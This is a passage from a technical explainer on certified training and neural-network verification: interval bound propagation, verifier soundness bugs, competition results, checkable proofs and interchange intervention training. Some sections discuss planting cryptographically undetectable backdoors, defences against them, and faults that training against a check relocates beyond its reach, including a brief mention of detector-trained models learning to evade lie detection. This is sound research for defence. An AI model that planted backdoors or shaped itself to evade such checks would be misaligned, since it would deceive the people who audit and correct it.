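The restrictions that make IBP exact also reduce the range of functions a network can learn easily. In their study of tightness, Mao and colleagues compared several training methods on the same four-layer CIFAR-10 network. Two of them, SABR and IBP-R, rely less on interval bounds than IBP does. The IBP-R accuracies come from earlier literature.

| ε | Method | Tightness | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
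|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial training | 0.001 | 81.2% | – |
| 2/255 | IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| 2/255 | IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial training | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| 8/255 | IBP-R | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

A tightness of 0.001 means that IBP's intervals are about a thousand times too wide, so nearly all the apparent variation cancels. Standard accuracy falls as tightness rises at both distances. At the smaller distance, certified accuracy also falls, so training with IBP made the networks far tighter than the final proof required. At the larger distance, the two tightest networks have the highest certified accuracy.

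The methods in this table differ in more than tightness, but SABR allows a cleaner comparison. It runs an attack to find an adversarial image, then applies IBP to a small box around that image. The box's radius is a chosen fraction of ε. Mao and colleagues varied only this fraction, with ε fixed at 2/255. As they reduced the fraction from 1 to 0.4, tightness fell sharply while standard and certified accuracy both improved.

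Most leading methods now use some compromise of this kind. MTL-IBP, for instance, minimises

(1 − α) · (loss on an attacked image) + α · (IBP loss)

with a fixed α between 0 and 1. An attack may miss the worst image, so its loss is a lower bound on the true worst case, and IBP's is an upper bound. A mixture falls somewhere between them and may underestimate the worst case. De Palma calls a loss expressive if changing α moves it continuously from one bound to the other.

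This is no longer strictly training on a provable bound, because a small training loss guarantees nothing by itself. The guarantee comes from a complete verifier that runs after training. This division of labour resembles the one Goodfire proposes for interpretability tools, except that the final check here is sound.

A network's depth and width also affect how well this training works. Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP, and the share of training images that IBP could certify was highest at seven layers. Widening the networks raised that share steadily, though by less each time. They attribute this to the initial bounds, which loosen exponentially with depth but much more slowly with width, so wide networks need less correction.

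### Stable ReLUs and faster proofs

Xiao and colleagues used a different kind of pressure, adding penalties to adversarial training to make a network easier for an exact verifier to analyse. Such a verifier is slow mainly because of unstable ReLUs, whose input may be negative for some permitted images and positive for others. The verifier has to consider both cases for each unstable ReLU, and each one can double the number of combinations. A network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, is therefore likely to be easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs, all unstable.

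The penalty for a ReLU with input interval [l, u] is −tanh(1 + u · l), which approaches 1 when the interval extends far on both sides of zero and −1 when it lies far to one side. On MNIST, networks trained with this penalty were 4 to 13 times faster to verify and lost less than half a percentage point of standard accuracy. A heavier penalty cut the number of unstable ReLUs by 84% and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered accuracy by one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, verification was only 1.6 to 3.7 times faster.

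Sparse weights had an even larger effect. With adversarial training alone, the verifier could prove robustness for 19% of a sample of MNIST images, with an hour for each. Xiao and colleagues then penalised large weights and set very small ones to zero, which raised the share to 89% with a limit of two minutes per image.

A network can become much easier to verify without becoming more robust. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the stability penalty nearly tripled the share of images with a proof, from 7.09% to 20.27%, but standard accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45% and accuracy under attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the share of images on which the network is robust, because a stronger attack could fool the network on more of them. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain in proofs mainly to faster verification, which let the verifier finish within two minutes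 on many more images.

They also remark that their methods seem to compress networks into simpler forms, and suggest that most networks have more weights than they need. They counted unstable ReLUs and measured verification times, but did not test whether people find the resulting networks easier to understand.

### What certified networks have in common

For CTBENCH, Mao, Balauca and Vechev also analyzed the trained networks, mostly on MNIST. They estimated the share of unstable neurons by adding random noise to each image 50 times and recording which neurons switched on or off. At the distance used in training, certified training produced fewer unstable neurons than adversarial training, and a third as many in one comparison. None of these methods includes Xiao and colleagues' penalty, so stability appears to follow from training on interval bounds in general.

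Certified networks also activate fewer neurons than ordinary networks, which activate about 43% of their neurons on an unaltered MNIST image. At ε = 0.1, two of the more advanced methods, TAPS and MTL-IBP, activated fewer neurons than IBP and had better standard and certified accuracy, so inactive neurons are not necessarily wasted capacity. At ε = 0.3, they activated more neurons than IBP. On CIFAR-10 at large distances, no certified method managed to keep more neurons active, which Mao, Balauca and Vechev regard as an unsolved problem.

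Networks trained with six different certified training methods tend to fail on the same images. Out of 10,000 MNIST test images at ε = 0.3, 452 could not be certified for any of the six networks, and 9,180 were certified for all six. If the networks had failed independently, the expected numbers would have been 0 and 6,816. The same pattern appeared with other verifiers, architectures and datasets. Some images are apparently hard to certify whichever method is used, so combining several certified networks would help less than their separate failure rates suggest.

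Certified training was also tested off distribution, on digits with 15 kinds of corruption, such as added stripes or altered brightness. It greatly improved accuracy for some corruptions and significantly reduced it for others. It did better than ordinary training on most of them but failed on brightness changes. Methods with higher certified accuracy were not consistently better on corrupted images.

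### Accuracy and scale in 2025 and 2026

The CTBENCH results, published at a machine learning conference in 2025, give the clearest evidence of the downsides of certification. The table compares MTL-IBP, which had the highest certified accuracy in all three settings, with ordinary training and a standard form of adversarial training. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

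| | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training: standard accuracy | 91.3% | 91.3% | 48.0% |
| Adversarial training: standard accuracy | 88.7% | 78.7% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial training: accuracy under attack | 72.4% | 35.9% | 33.2% |
| MTL-IBP: standard accuracy | 78.8% | 54.3% | 36.0% |
| MTL-IBP: accuracy under attack | 67.7% | 36.0% | 28.5% |
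| MTL-IBP: certified accuracy | 64.4% | 35.4% | 27.7% |

The adversarially trained networks have almost no certified accuracy. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each image and could not certify any of the first ten. The networks may be about as robust as they appear under attack, but nobody can prove it with a reasonable amount of computation.

These figures separate the accuracy lost by training for robustness from the accuracy lost by training for a provable bound. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 13 percentage points compared with ordinary training. MTL-IBP lowers it by another 24 points, although the two methods resist attacks about equally well. The loss is much smaller on MNIST at ε = 0.1, where the task is easy for a network of this size. There, MTL-IBP reaches 99.2% standard accuracy, compared with 99.5% for ordinary training, and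 98.4% certified accuracy.

Progress has been slower than individual papers suggest. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, published results implied that the best recent method had reduced the certified error of interval bound propagation (IBP) by about 8%. When Mao, Balauca and Vechev tuned both methods properly, the reduction was 2.5%.

Two papers from 2026 try to recover some of the lost accuracy by distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. De Palma trains the teacher on attacks, then trains the student on a mixture of attack and IBP losses, plus a term that pulls the student's last hidden layer towards the teacher's. The students have much higher certified accuracy than the teacher.

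In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) match the student to the teacher at the output instead. The student is trained to give the same class probabilities on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the original, while a separate IBP term keeps the bounds tight. They prove that the first term has the same effect as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct labels. They report the highest certified accuracy so far on several benchmarks, and a gain of up to 5.4 percentage points over matching hidden layers in an otherwise identical set-up. De Palma nevertheless says the standard accuracy of the best certified networks is still far from ideal.

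All of this work uses small networks and small images. The usual architecture is a seven-layer convolutional network from Gowal and colleagues, whose largest CIFAR-10 model had 17 million weights. The smallest language model in the previous section's detector experiments has about 60 times as many.

Gowal and colleagues also tried ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with the images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. At ε = 1/255 they certified 6.1% of the images, compared with 0.1% for a network that always gives the same answer. Standard accuracy fell from 51% to 16%. A complete verifier was too slow for that network, so the certificates came from IBP alone.

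Higher figures on ImageNet come from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and derives a guarantee from the results. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 72.3% standard accuracy and, at one setting, 32.7% certified accuracy. Smoothing certificates hold only with high probability and usually limit the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel, so these figures are not comparable with those above.

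## What a certificate leaves unconstrained

A network with a valid certificate may still misbehave on inputs outside the specification, or in ways the specification does not cover. Only a wider specification helps with these problems. The deployed program may also differ from the function in the proof, and the verifier may have a bug. Better verification tools can help with both.

### Inputs outside the specified set

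A network with a single input is enough to show how training on a bound can leave a fault untouched. Suppose the intended function is f(x) = x, and the network computes

f(x) = x + 10 · ReLU(x − 2).

The specification requires f(x) to be at most 1 for every x between 0 and 1. On that interval x − 2 lies between −2 and −1, so the ReLU always outputs 0, and interval bound propagation gives [0, 1] as the range of f. The bound is exact and the certificate is correct, but at x = 3, outside the interval, the network outputs 13.

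Training on the bound will not correct this. The extra unit has the form a · ReLU(x − c), with a = 10 and c = 2. The upper bound on f is 1 + a · ReLU(1 − c), which equals 1 for every a as long as c is at least 1. Small changes to a or c therefore leave the bound unchanged, and training on it gives no gradient that would remove the unit. A tighter bounding method would not help either, because the bound is already exact. In the previous section, training on interval bounds eliminated a pair of cancelling units because they made the bound loose, even though they never affected the output. The unit here changes the output a great deal without loosening the bound.

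Other parts of training may still remove the unit. Correctly labelled examples near x = 3 would produce a task loss that opposes it. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, would gradually reduce the unit's weights if nothing in the data supported them. But if the training data reward an output of 13 at x = 3, the certificate does not prevent the model from learning that output.

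### Behaviour left alone and behaviour moved

In this example, training leaves an existing fault unchanged. The same formula can also show how training might relocate a fault from inside the specified set to outside it. If the unit starts at c = 0.5, it switches on inside the certified interval. At x = 1 the network then outputs 6, which violates the specification by 5.

The size of the violation is a · (1 − c). Its derivative is 1 − c = 0.5 with respect to a, and −a = −10 with respect to c. Gradient descent therefore raises c twenty times as fast as it lowers a. With very small steps, a² − (1 − c)² stays constant, so when c reaches 1 and the violation disappears, a has fallen only from 10 to about 9.99. The network now passes, and the unit keeps almost all its strength just outside the interval.

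If a starts at 0.2, it reaches zero before c reaches 1, and training instead removes the weak unit. The table assumes that only a and c change and that only the bound influences them. The correct value of f(3) is 3.

| Unit before training | f(3) before | Unit after training | f(3) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 10, c = 2 | 13 | unchanged | 13 |
| a = 10, c = 0.5 | 28 | a ≈ 9.99, c = 1 | 23 |
| a = 0.2, c = 0.5 | 3.5 | a = 0, c ≈ 0.54 | 3 |

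The calculation shows that relocation is possible under a sound and exact check, but neither it nor the certified-training experiments described so far show how often relocation happens in real networks. The closest evidence is the mixed result on corrupted digits, which shows that training under the bound changes behaviour outside the certified set. But Mao, Balauca and Vechev did not trace the failures there to faults that had once been inside the set. To do so, an experimenter would have to find a fault inside the set, train one copy of the network with the bound and another without, and look for the same fault outside the set in both.

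Certified training could plausibly relocate faults, but no one has yet demonstrated this in a realistic network. Showing that training leaves some faults alone doesn't require such an experiment, because it leaves alone any fault in a region where the bound gives no gradient.

### Choosing the set of inputs

The obvious remedy is to certify a larger set. How well this works depends on whether anyone can describe the intended inputs mathematically, which is hard for language. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark called safeNLP, in which one task is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network classifies the list. The designers generated versions of each sentence with typing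 errors or different wording, then took the smallest box containing the resulting points. The specification requires the network to classify every point in that box correctly.

Such a box may leave out rewordings that the designers did not generate, and the certificate does not apply to those. It may also contain points that don't correspond to any sentence. The two leading verifiers decided all 1,080 instances, proving 418 and finding counterexamples in the other 662, but any of these counterexamples may be a list of numbers that no sentence produces. The proofs also don't cover the language model that converts sentences into numbers.

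Some control problems allow much better coverage. Another benchmark in the competition concerns systems with two to six state variables, such as position and speed. Its specifications cover an entire bounded state space, so no ordinary inputs within it go unchecked. To make this possible, its designers built the equations for the system's motion into the network under test, so the value of the guarantee depends on how accurately those equations describe the real system.

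### Properties missing from the specification

Even on inputs inside the set, a certificate constrains only what the specification covers. In the competition's object-detection benchmark, an extreme example, the network divides an image into a 13 by 13 grid and proposes five boxes per cell, 845 in all. An instance passes if, under every permitted change to the image, at least one box identifies the right object with enough confidence. The network could report imaginary objects in all the other boxes and still pass. If developers trained on a bound for this property, the penalty would vanish once one box was reliably correct, and only the task loss would penalize false objects in the others.

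Adding properties one at a time leaves a similar problem. ACAS Xu is a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Researchers wrote ten properties for it in 2017, and developers have tested verifiers on them ever since. The competition checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. Of the resulting 186 instances, 139 hold and 47 fail.

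Until 2026, the competition's specification language could not express properties that compare two runs of the same network. One such property is monotonicity, which can require that raising one input never lowers a given output, so a verifier has to analyze a pair of inputs together. The version of the language adopted that year allows such comparisons. One of the new benchmarks, whose name indicates that it tests monotonicity on ACAS Xu networks, has 50 instances. Four verifiers found a counterexample to every instance, and a fifth found counterexamples to 47. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of this benchmark, and its designers may have selected cases they expected to fail. Still, the results show that a richer specification language can let verifiers find violations that the older one could not describe.

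### Errors in the verifier

The remaining gaps are between the proof and the program that people run. *No Soundness in the Real World* explains that current verifiers bound the output of a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds its numbers and may add them in varying orders, so its output can fall outside the proven bounds.

Bugs in a verifier can be hard to notice. Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network on that input, but no such run can confirm a report that no counterexample exists. Competition organisers therefore compare verifiers and reject a claimed proof if another program produces a valid counterexample. This comparison misses a false proof when no program can find a counterexample.

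This happened in 2023 with the unsound Marabou proofs that the first section traced to an external solver. The benchmark consisted of vision transformers, a type of image network. No participant found a counterexample to any instance, so comparing verifiers did not expose the error.

Zhou and colleagues designed SoundnessBench to supply the missing answers. Each of its 206 planted counterexamples makes a particular robustness claim false, so any verifier that reports a proof of that claim must have a bug. The networks are small and work on random data because the benchmark is meant to expose bugs in verifiers, not to measure how large a network they can handle. It also includes instances without a planted counterexample, so that developers cannot assume every claim is false. The table gives the number of false proofs, calculated from the published percentages. Two figures for the same verifier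 correspond to two ways of splitting a problem into smaller cases.

| Verifier | False proofs | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 or 7 | Networks with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 10 or 4 | Networks with average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Networks with tanh units, and vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because they used the same software library to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer replaces each patch of an image with its average. The library assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap and gave wrong bounds, without any warning, when they did. Its developers have since corrected the error. Marabou's developers suspected the external solver again, but Zhou and colleagues could not establish the cause.

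Agreement between verifiers is good evidence only if they would make different mistakes. These two programs share a library, and on one network both reported proofs for all nine false claims, so their agreement would have seemed to confirm the results.

A clean result on SoundnessBench is also limited evidence, because a verifier can't report a false proof on an instance it leaves unresolved. No verifier reported a false proof on the simplest convolutional networks, but they proved only 7.5% to 47.5% of the instances without a planted counterexample within the 100-second limit. PyRAT and the newer Marabou could not process the vision transformers.

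### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, so developers have a strong reason to avoid errors. Its published error counts need careful interpretation because they include missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs.

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report the results under two rules, after finding that rounding could make a counterexample work on one machine and fail on another. The strict rule required a counterexample to work exactly on the organisers' machine. The tolerant rule also accepted one that missed by at most a millionth.

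| Verifier | Errors, strict rule | Errors, tolerant rule |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

For every verifier in the table, the number of accepted proofs fell by exactly as much as the number of errors rose, so all 433 additional errors were claimed proofs. SobolBox accounts for 382 of them. It searches for the network's most extreme outputs without proving that it has found them, and the 2026 competition report describes its positive results as "high-confidence but unsound".

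The other 51 were not necessarily false proofs. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance changes the problem, so a property can hold exactly while its relaxed version fails. They tightened the rule for 2026. Under the new rule, a counterexample must lie exactly within the permitted input set. If its output narrowly misses the target, it incurs no penalty but cannot overturn a proof.

Eight of the 13 verifiers in the main track received penalties in 2026. Agate, an unfinished program, had 955, which its developer partly blames on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14 and ACT 10, while α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, had one. Because the rule changed and the totals mix different types of error, they can't be used to judge whether verifiers have become more or less sound since 2025.

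Benchmarks with known answers are easier to interpret. One consists of 100 logical formulas converted into networks. Half of the formulas have a solution, and four verifiers answered all 100 instances correctly. The competition also used a new version of SoundnessBench, with two networks and 60 instances. Five verifiers each proved 14 instances, the most credited to any verifier. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to another 45 and had one penalty, although its team had proposed the benchmark. NeuralSAT had eight penalties. The published totals do not separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples, so even with known answers, the penalties give only an upper limit on the number of false proofs.

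The problem from 2023 also returned on the vision transformer benchmark from that year, where ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances. The next best verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved 123, and no program found a counterexample. ACT received full marks. Its claims may all be true, but the competition had no way to confirm those that no other verifier could prove.

This matters for certified training because the networks it produces give rise to some of the hardest instances. A new benchmark draws 60 instances from six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, one of the methods in the previous section. Only four verifiers could prove any of them, with α,β-CROWN proving the most (27) and PyRAT the fewest (6). Comparing verifiers is therefore least informative on the instances that are hardest to prove.

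### Proofs that another program can check

A proof-producing verifier records its reasoning in a form that a separate program can check. The checker does not have to search for a proof, so it can be much smaller and simpler than the verifier.

Consider a network that computes g(x) = x + ReLU(x − 0.5), and the claim that g(x) is at most 1.5 for x between 0 and 1. A verifier might split the interval at 0.5 and record the following proof:

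- If x is at most 0.5, the ReLU outputs 0. Then g(x) = x, which is at most 0.5.
- If x is at least 0.5, the ReLU outputs x − 0.5. Then g(x) = 2x − 0.5. Doubling the inequality x ≤ 1 gives 2x ≤ 2, so g(x) is at most 1.5.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover the whole interval, that each formula is right for its case, and that each inequality follows from the ones before it. If a bug had made the verifier skip the second case, the checker would reject the proof because part of the interval was missing. For a real network the record may contain a huge number of cases, each with a list of multipliers for combining inequalities, but every step is simple to check.

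With such a record, users don't have to trust the verifier's code. That is useful for a program like Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Vibecheck came second in 2026 without a single penalty. The lack of penalties is encouraging, but for proofs it means only that no other program produced a valid counterexample, whereas a checked proof would establish each result directly.

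The same separation would help in training. Developers could use fast, unverified code to compute bounds while the weights are still changing, then require a checkable proof for the finished network. A bug in the training code might steer the network towards layers whose bounds the code underestimates, a case of Goodharting against an unsound check. The final proof would then fail, and the developers would lose the training run but not receive a false certificate.

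Proof-producing verifiers are not yet a general solution. Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof production methods are tied to particular verifiers, so they cannot test most others. The checker can also have bugs, and it must interpret the network's layers correctly. If it made the same mistake about overlapping patches as the shared library, it would accept the same false proofs. The organisers of the 2025 and 2026 competitions both name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

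### Undetectable backdoors

All these tools check the claim in the specification. In a different line of research, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an examiner with limited computing power cannot find every hidden fault in a network, however ingenious the examiner is.

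They consider a client who pays someone else to train a classifier. A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets the trainer use a secret key to make slight changes to an input that switch the classifier's answer. They prove two kinds of result, which differ in how much the examiner can see.

In the black-box case, the examiner can only submit inputs and observe outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient examiner can find an input on which the altered version differs from the original. An efficient examiner is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

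In the white-box case, where the examiner has the weights and the training data, the theorem covers only certain simple models, in which training draws the first layer at random and fits the rest. For one such family, random Fourier features, no efficient examiner can tell an honestly trained model from one with a backdoor appreciably better than by guessing, assuming that a problem related to lattice cryptography is hard to solve.

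The white-box result implies that an efficient, sound verifier must almost always fail to certify honest models of this kind at a distance ε large enough to include the trainer's changes, even if the models are perfectly robust. The verifier can never certify a backdoored model at that distance around an input that the key can exploit, because the certificate would be false. If it often certified honest models, running it would distinguish the two kinds of model, which the result rules out.

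If a sound verifier does certify a network around an image, no key can change the classification within the certified distance. Certified training aims to produce networks that a verifier can verify, and the theorem does not imply that such networks are rare or useless. But a certificate does not rule out a backdoor that needs a larger change to the image, such as the white square from the first section.

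### Defences that do not require detection

It may be possible to disable a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024) develop this idea in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Their methods rely on known structure in the correct answers and do not depend on the suspect model's internals.

In a simplified version, the correct answer is a linear function h of whole numbers modulo a prime, so h(x) = h(x + r) − h(r) for every r. The user picks r at random, queries the suspect model on x + r and r instead of x, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each query on its own is uniformly random, so an attacker who chose x cannot steer either one towards the backdoor. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 2%. Repeating this with new values of r and taking the most common result makes an error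 much less likely.

The actual results cover functions that are close to linear or polynomial, and functions whose Fourier representation has a few large terms. Applying them requires only the model's outputs, but the user must already know that the correct answers have this kind of structure. No comparable formula is available for recognising a cat, let alone for deciding whether a chatbot's reply is honest.

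*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, defines a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker receives a randomly chosen input, the trigger, and alters a function so that its output changes on the trigger but stays the same almost everywhere else. The defender sees the function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. This is easier than examining a model in advance, because the defender already has the suspicious input.

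Whether the defender can win depends on how complicated the functions are. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples, an efficient defence exists. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, trains a new model on them, and compares the two on the input being checked. The random examples are unlikely to include the trigger, so the new model will probably give the normal answer on it, and a disagreement reveals the backdoor.

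Some classes are easier to defend than to learn, so the converse does not hold. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, however, no efficient defence works for all functions computable by polynomial-size circuits. Large neural networks can represent such circuits, so a general defence for arbitrary weights is unlikely. The positive results also depend on the trigger coming from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, so they do not cover an attacker who can choose an unusual trigger, such as a pattern that never appears in normal images.

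### Malicious trainers and gradient descent

These theorems concern someone who chooses weights to deceive an examiner. They do not obviously apply to ordinary gradient descent, which uses no secret key and is not designed to deceive.

Under the cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can find every harmful behaviour in every network from its weights alone, whoever or whatever produced the weights. A guarantee must therefore rely on something more, such as a restriction on the networks, control over how they were trained, or a narrower property to check. Certified training restricts the networks to those for which a particular proof succeeds.

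The theorems don't establish how likely gradient descent is to reach an undetectable fault. A cryptographic backdoor requires weights that precisely fit a secret key. The task loss in ordinary training doesn't reward such weights, because inputs that activate the backdoor almost never occur unless someone has the key. For the same reason, an accidental backdoor of this kind would do little harm. Accidental faults matter when real inputs can trigger them, and testers have a chance of finding those faults by using such inputs.

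Training against a check weakens this reassurance somewhat, since the penalty can favour faults that the check misses. The detector experiments found this effect with lies. But the pressure stops once the check in use misses the fault, and nothing then pushes the fault to become undetectable by every efficient test. The certificate in the earlier example missed the relocated unit completely, but anyone who ran the network at x = 3 would see it.

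## Training a network to match a causal model

Training against a causal check puts pressure on parts of a network that a bound on outputs may leave unconstrained. It can still miss a component that is active on every input if the explanation doesn't include that component. Certified training missed the unit in the earlier example because the unit was inactive on the certified inputs.

### Interchange intervention training

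Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned the interchange intervention from a test into a training method. The designer first writes down a causal model of the task and decides which neurons will hold each of its variables. The alignment is therefore a plan for the network, whereas in an ordinary causal check it is a claim about a finished one. Each training step then has four parts:

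1. Draw two inputs, a base b and a source s, and pick a variable V of the causal model.
2. Run the causal model on b, but give V the value it takes on s. The output becomes the label.
3. Run the network on b, but give the neurons aligned with V the values they take on s.
4. Adjust the weights so that the network's output moves towards the label.

One task uses a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit is a pointer to the answer, which is the top-right digit if the pointer is 0 to 3, the bottom-left if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right if it is 7 to 9. The causal model has one variable for each digit and a rule that looks up the answer. Suppose the base shows 2 and 5 in the top row and 9 and 6 in the bottom row, so the answer is 5. If the source has 8 as its pointer, swapping in its pointer neurons should change the answer to 6. A network that had learned a shortcut to the right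 answers would probably fail on such swaps, and training would correct it.

For one variable, the penalty is

C(θ) = sum over all b and s of ℓ(M(b, s), N(b, s, θ))

where M(b, s) is the causal model's output in step 2, N(b, s, θ) is the network's output in step 3, and ℓ is an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy. In practice training uses a sample of pairs. Gradients pass through the swapped values. The weights that feed the swapped neurons can therefore receive two corrections, one from the run on the base and one from the run on the source.

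Multi-task training is an easier way to put a variable into a network. It trains the chosen neurons to encode the right value, but it doesn't ensure that the rest of the network uses that value. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes ten networks built to show this problem on a Boolean version of the digit grid. In each, one internal bit encodes the pointer correctly, but the network uses a second encoder of the pointer to compute its output. Swapping the bit wouldn't change the output, so the interchange penalty would be large.

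Geiger and colleagues compared their method, interchange intervention training, with multi-task training and with adding training data generated from the causal model. They tested the methods on the digit grid, on following written commands in a grid world, and on judging the logical relation between two sentences. Their method generalised best to new combinations and matched the causal model most closely on all three tasks.

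### What zero loss guarantees

If C(θ) is zero over all pairs of inputs, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that every aligned swap has the same effect in both. This is a soundness theorem of the kind described in the first section. A small example from Geiger and colleagues shows that the converse is false.

The task is logical "and". The inputs p and q are 1 for true and 0 for false, and the network computes

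h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q

h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1 is above zero. It is right on all four inputs. The alignment assigns p to h₁ and q to h₂. Now take the base (true, true) and swap in h₁ from the source (true, false). Since p is true in both, the answer should stay "true". But h₁ falls from 0.50 to 0.45, because it also contains a little of q, and the sum is now exactly zero. The network answers "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%.

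A single training step on one such swap raised the accuracy to 100%. It increased the two main weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and adjusted the bias and the output weights, but left the two weights of 0.05 unchanged. Each hidden value still depends slightly on the wrong variable, though now too little to change any answer, and the loss is still above zero. Geiger and colleagues regard it as an advantage that accuracy can reach 100% before the loss reaches zero, since real training never reaches a loss of exactly zero. It also means that a network can have 100% accuracy despite some leakage between variables, as long as the leakage never changes the winning class.

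High accuracy on a sample of pairs supports the explanation on those pairs, but *PLOT* (2026) points out that this does not by itself establish an exact abstraction. The theorem's coverage is also limited, because interchange intervention training never swaps the non-aligned components. The formal definition in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) puts these components in a group of leftovers.

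### Components outside the alignment

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, explain the resulting gap with a network that should compute 3x + 2 and has three components, only one of them aligned. One way to fill in the details is to let the output be A + B + C, with

A = 3x + 2, B = x, C = −x.

A is aligned with the causal model's only variable, and B and C are not aligned with anything. The table shows what happens on the base x = 1 when different components take their values from the source x = 4.

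| Swapped | A | B | C | Output | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| A | 14 | 1 | −1 | 14 | 14 |
| B | 5 | 4 | −1 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 1 | −4 | 2 | 5 |
| B and C | 5 | 4 | −4 | 5 | 5 |

Interchange intervention training swaps only A, and the network passes for every base b and source s, since the output after the swap is (3s + 2) + b − b = 3s + 2. The loss is zero, and it would still be zero if B and C were kx and −kx for any number k, so training has no gradient that would shrink the pair. Interval bound propagation does shrink such a pair, because the cancellation loosens its bound.

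The last row of the table suggests that B and C are harmless, at least on these inputs, because their contributions cancel. They affect the output once the cancellation stops. If C saturates at −10, so that it equals −x only up to x = 10, the network gives 72 instead of 62 at x = 20. If every training input is below 10, neither the task loss nor the swaps of A will reveal this error.

Leftover components can also perform part of the computation. Suppose B comes earlier in the network and holds x, and A computes 3B + 2 from it. Swapping A still gives the right answer every time, but the explanation describes only the end of the computation, and any error in B carries over into A. In both cases the aligned component passes its test while unlisted components affect the output, which is what the relocation hypothesis predicts for a causal check.

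### The strict version

Gupta and colleagues add a second penalty, which they call the strictness loss. It swaps a non-aligned component and penalises any change in the answer:

S(θ) = sum over all b and s of ℓ(y, N′(b, s, θ))

Here y is the correct output for the base, and N′ is the network's output on the base after one randomly chosen non-aligned component is set to its value on the source. With a squared error and B = kx, swapping B adds k(s − b) to the output, so the loss is k²(s − b)² and training drives k towards zero. Causal scrubbing also requires that a swap should leave behaviour unchanged. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a test that resamples activations in ways that should preserve behaviour.

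Strict interchange intervention training repeats three updates. The first reduces the original interchange loss, and the second reduces the strictness loss. The third reduces the ordinary task loss, so that the network doesn't learn to behave well only under intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy measures performance on the aligned swaps, while strict interchange intervention accuracy is the share of non-aligned swaps that leave the network's output unchanged. The A, B, C network would score 100% on the first measure and close to zero on the second.

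To test the method, Gupta and colleagues needed tasks with a known algorithm. They used Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into the weights of a transformer, the architecture of modern language models. A compiled transformer implements its program, but most of its weights are zero, so it does not resemble a trained network. Gupta and colleagues used each compiled transformer as the causal model and trained a new transformer to match it. The components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the two main building blocks of a transformer. The new networks had up to four heads per layer, which left some heads outside the alignment.

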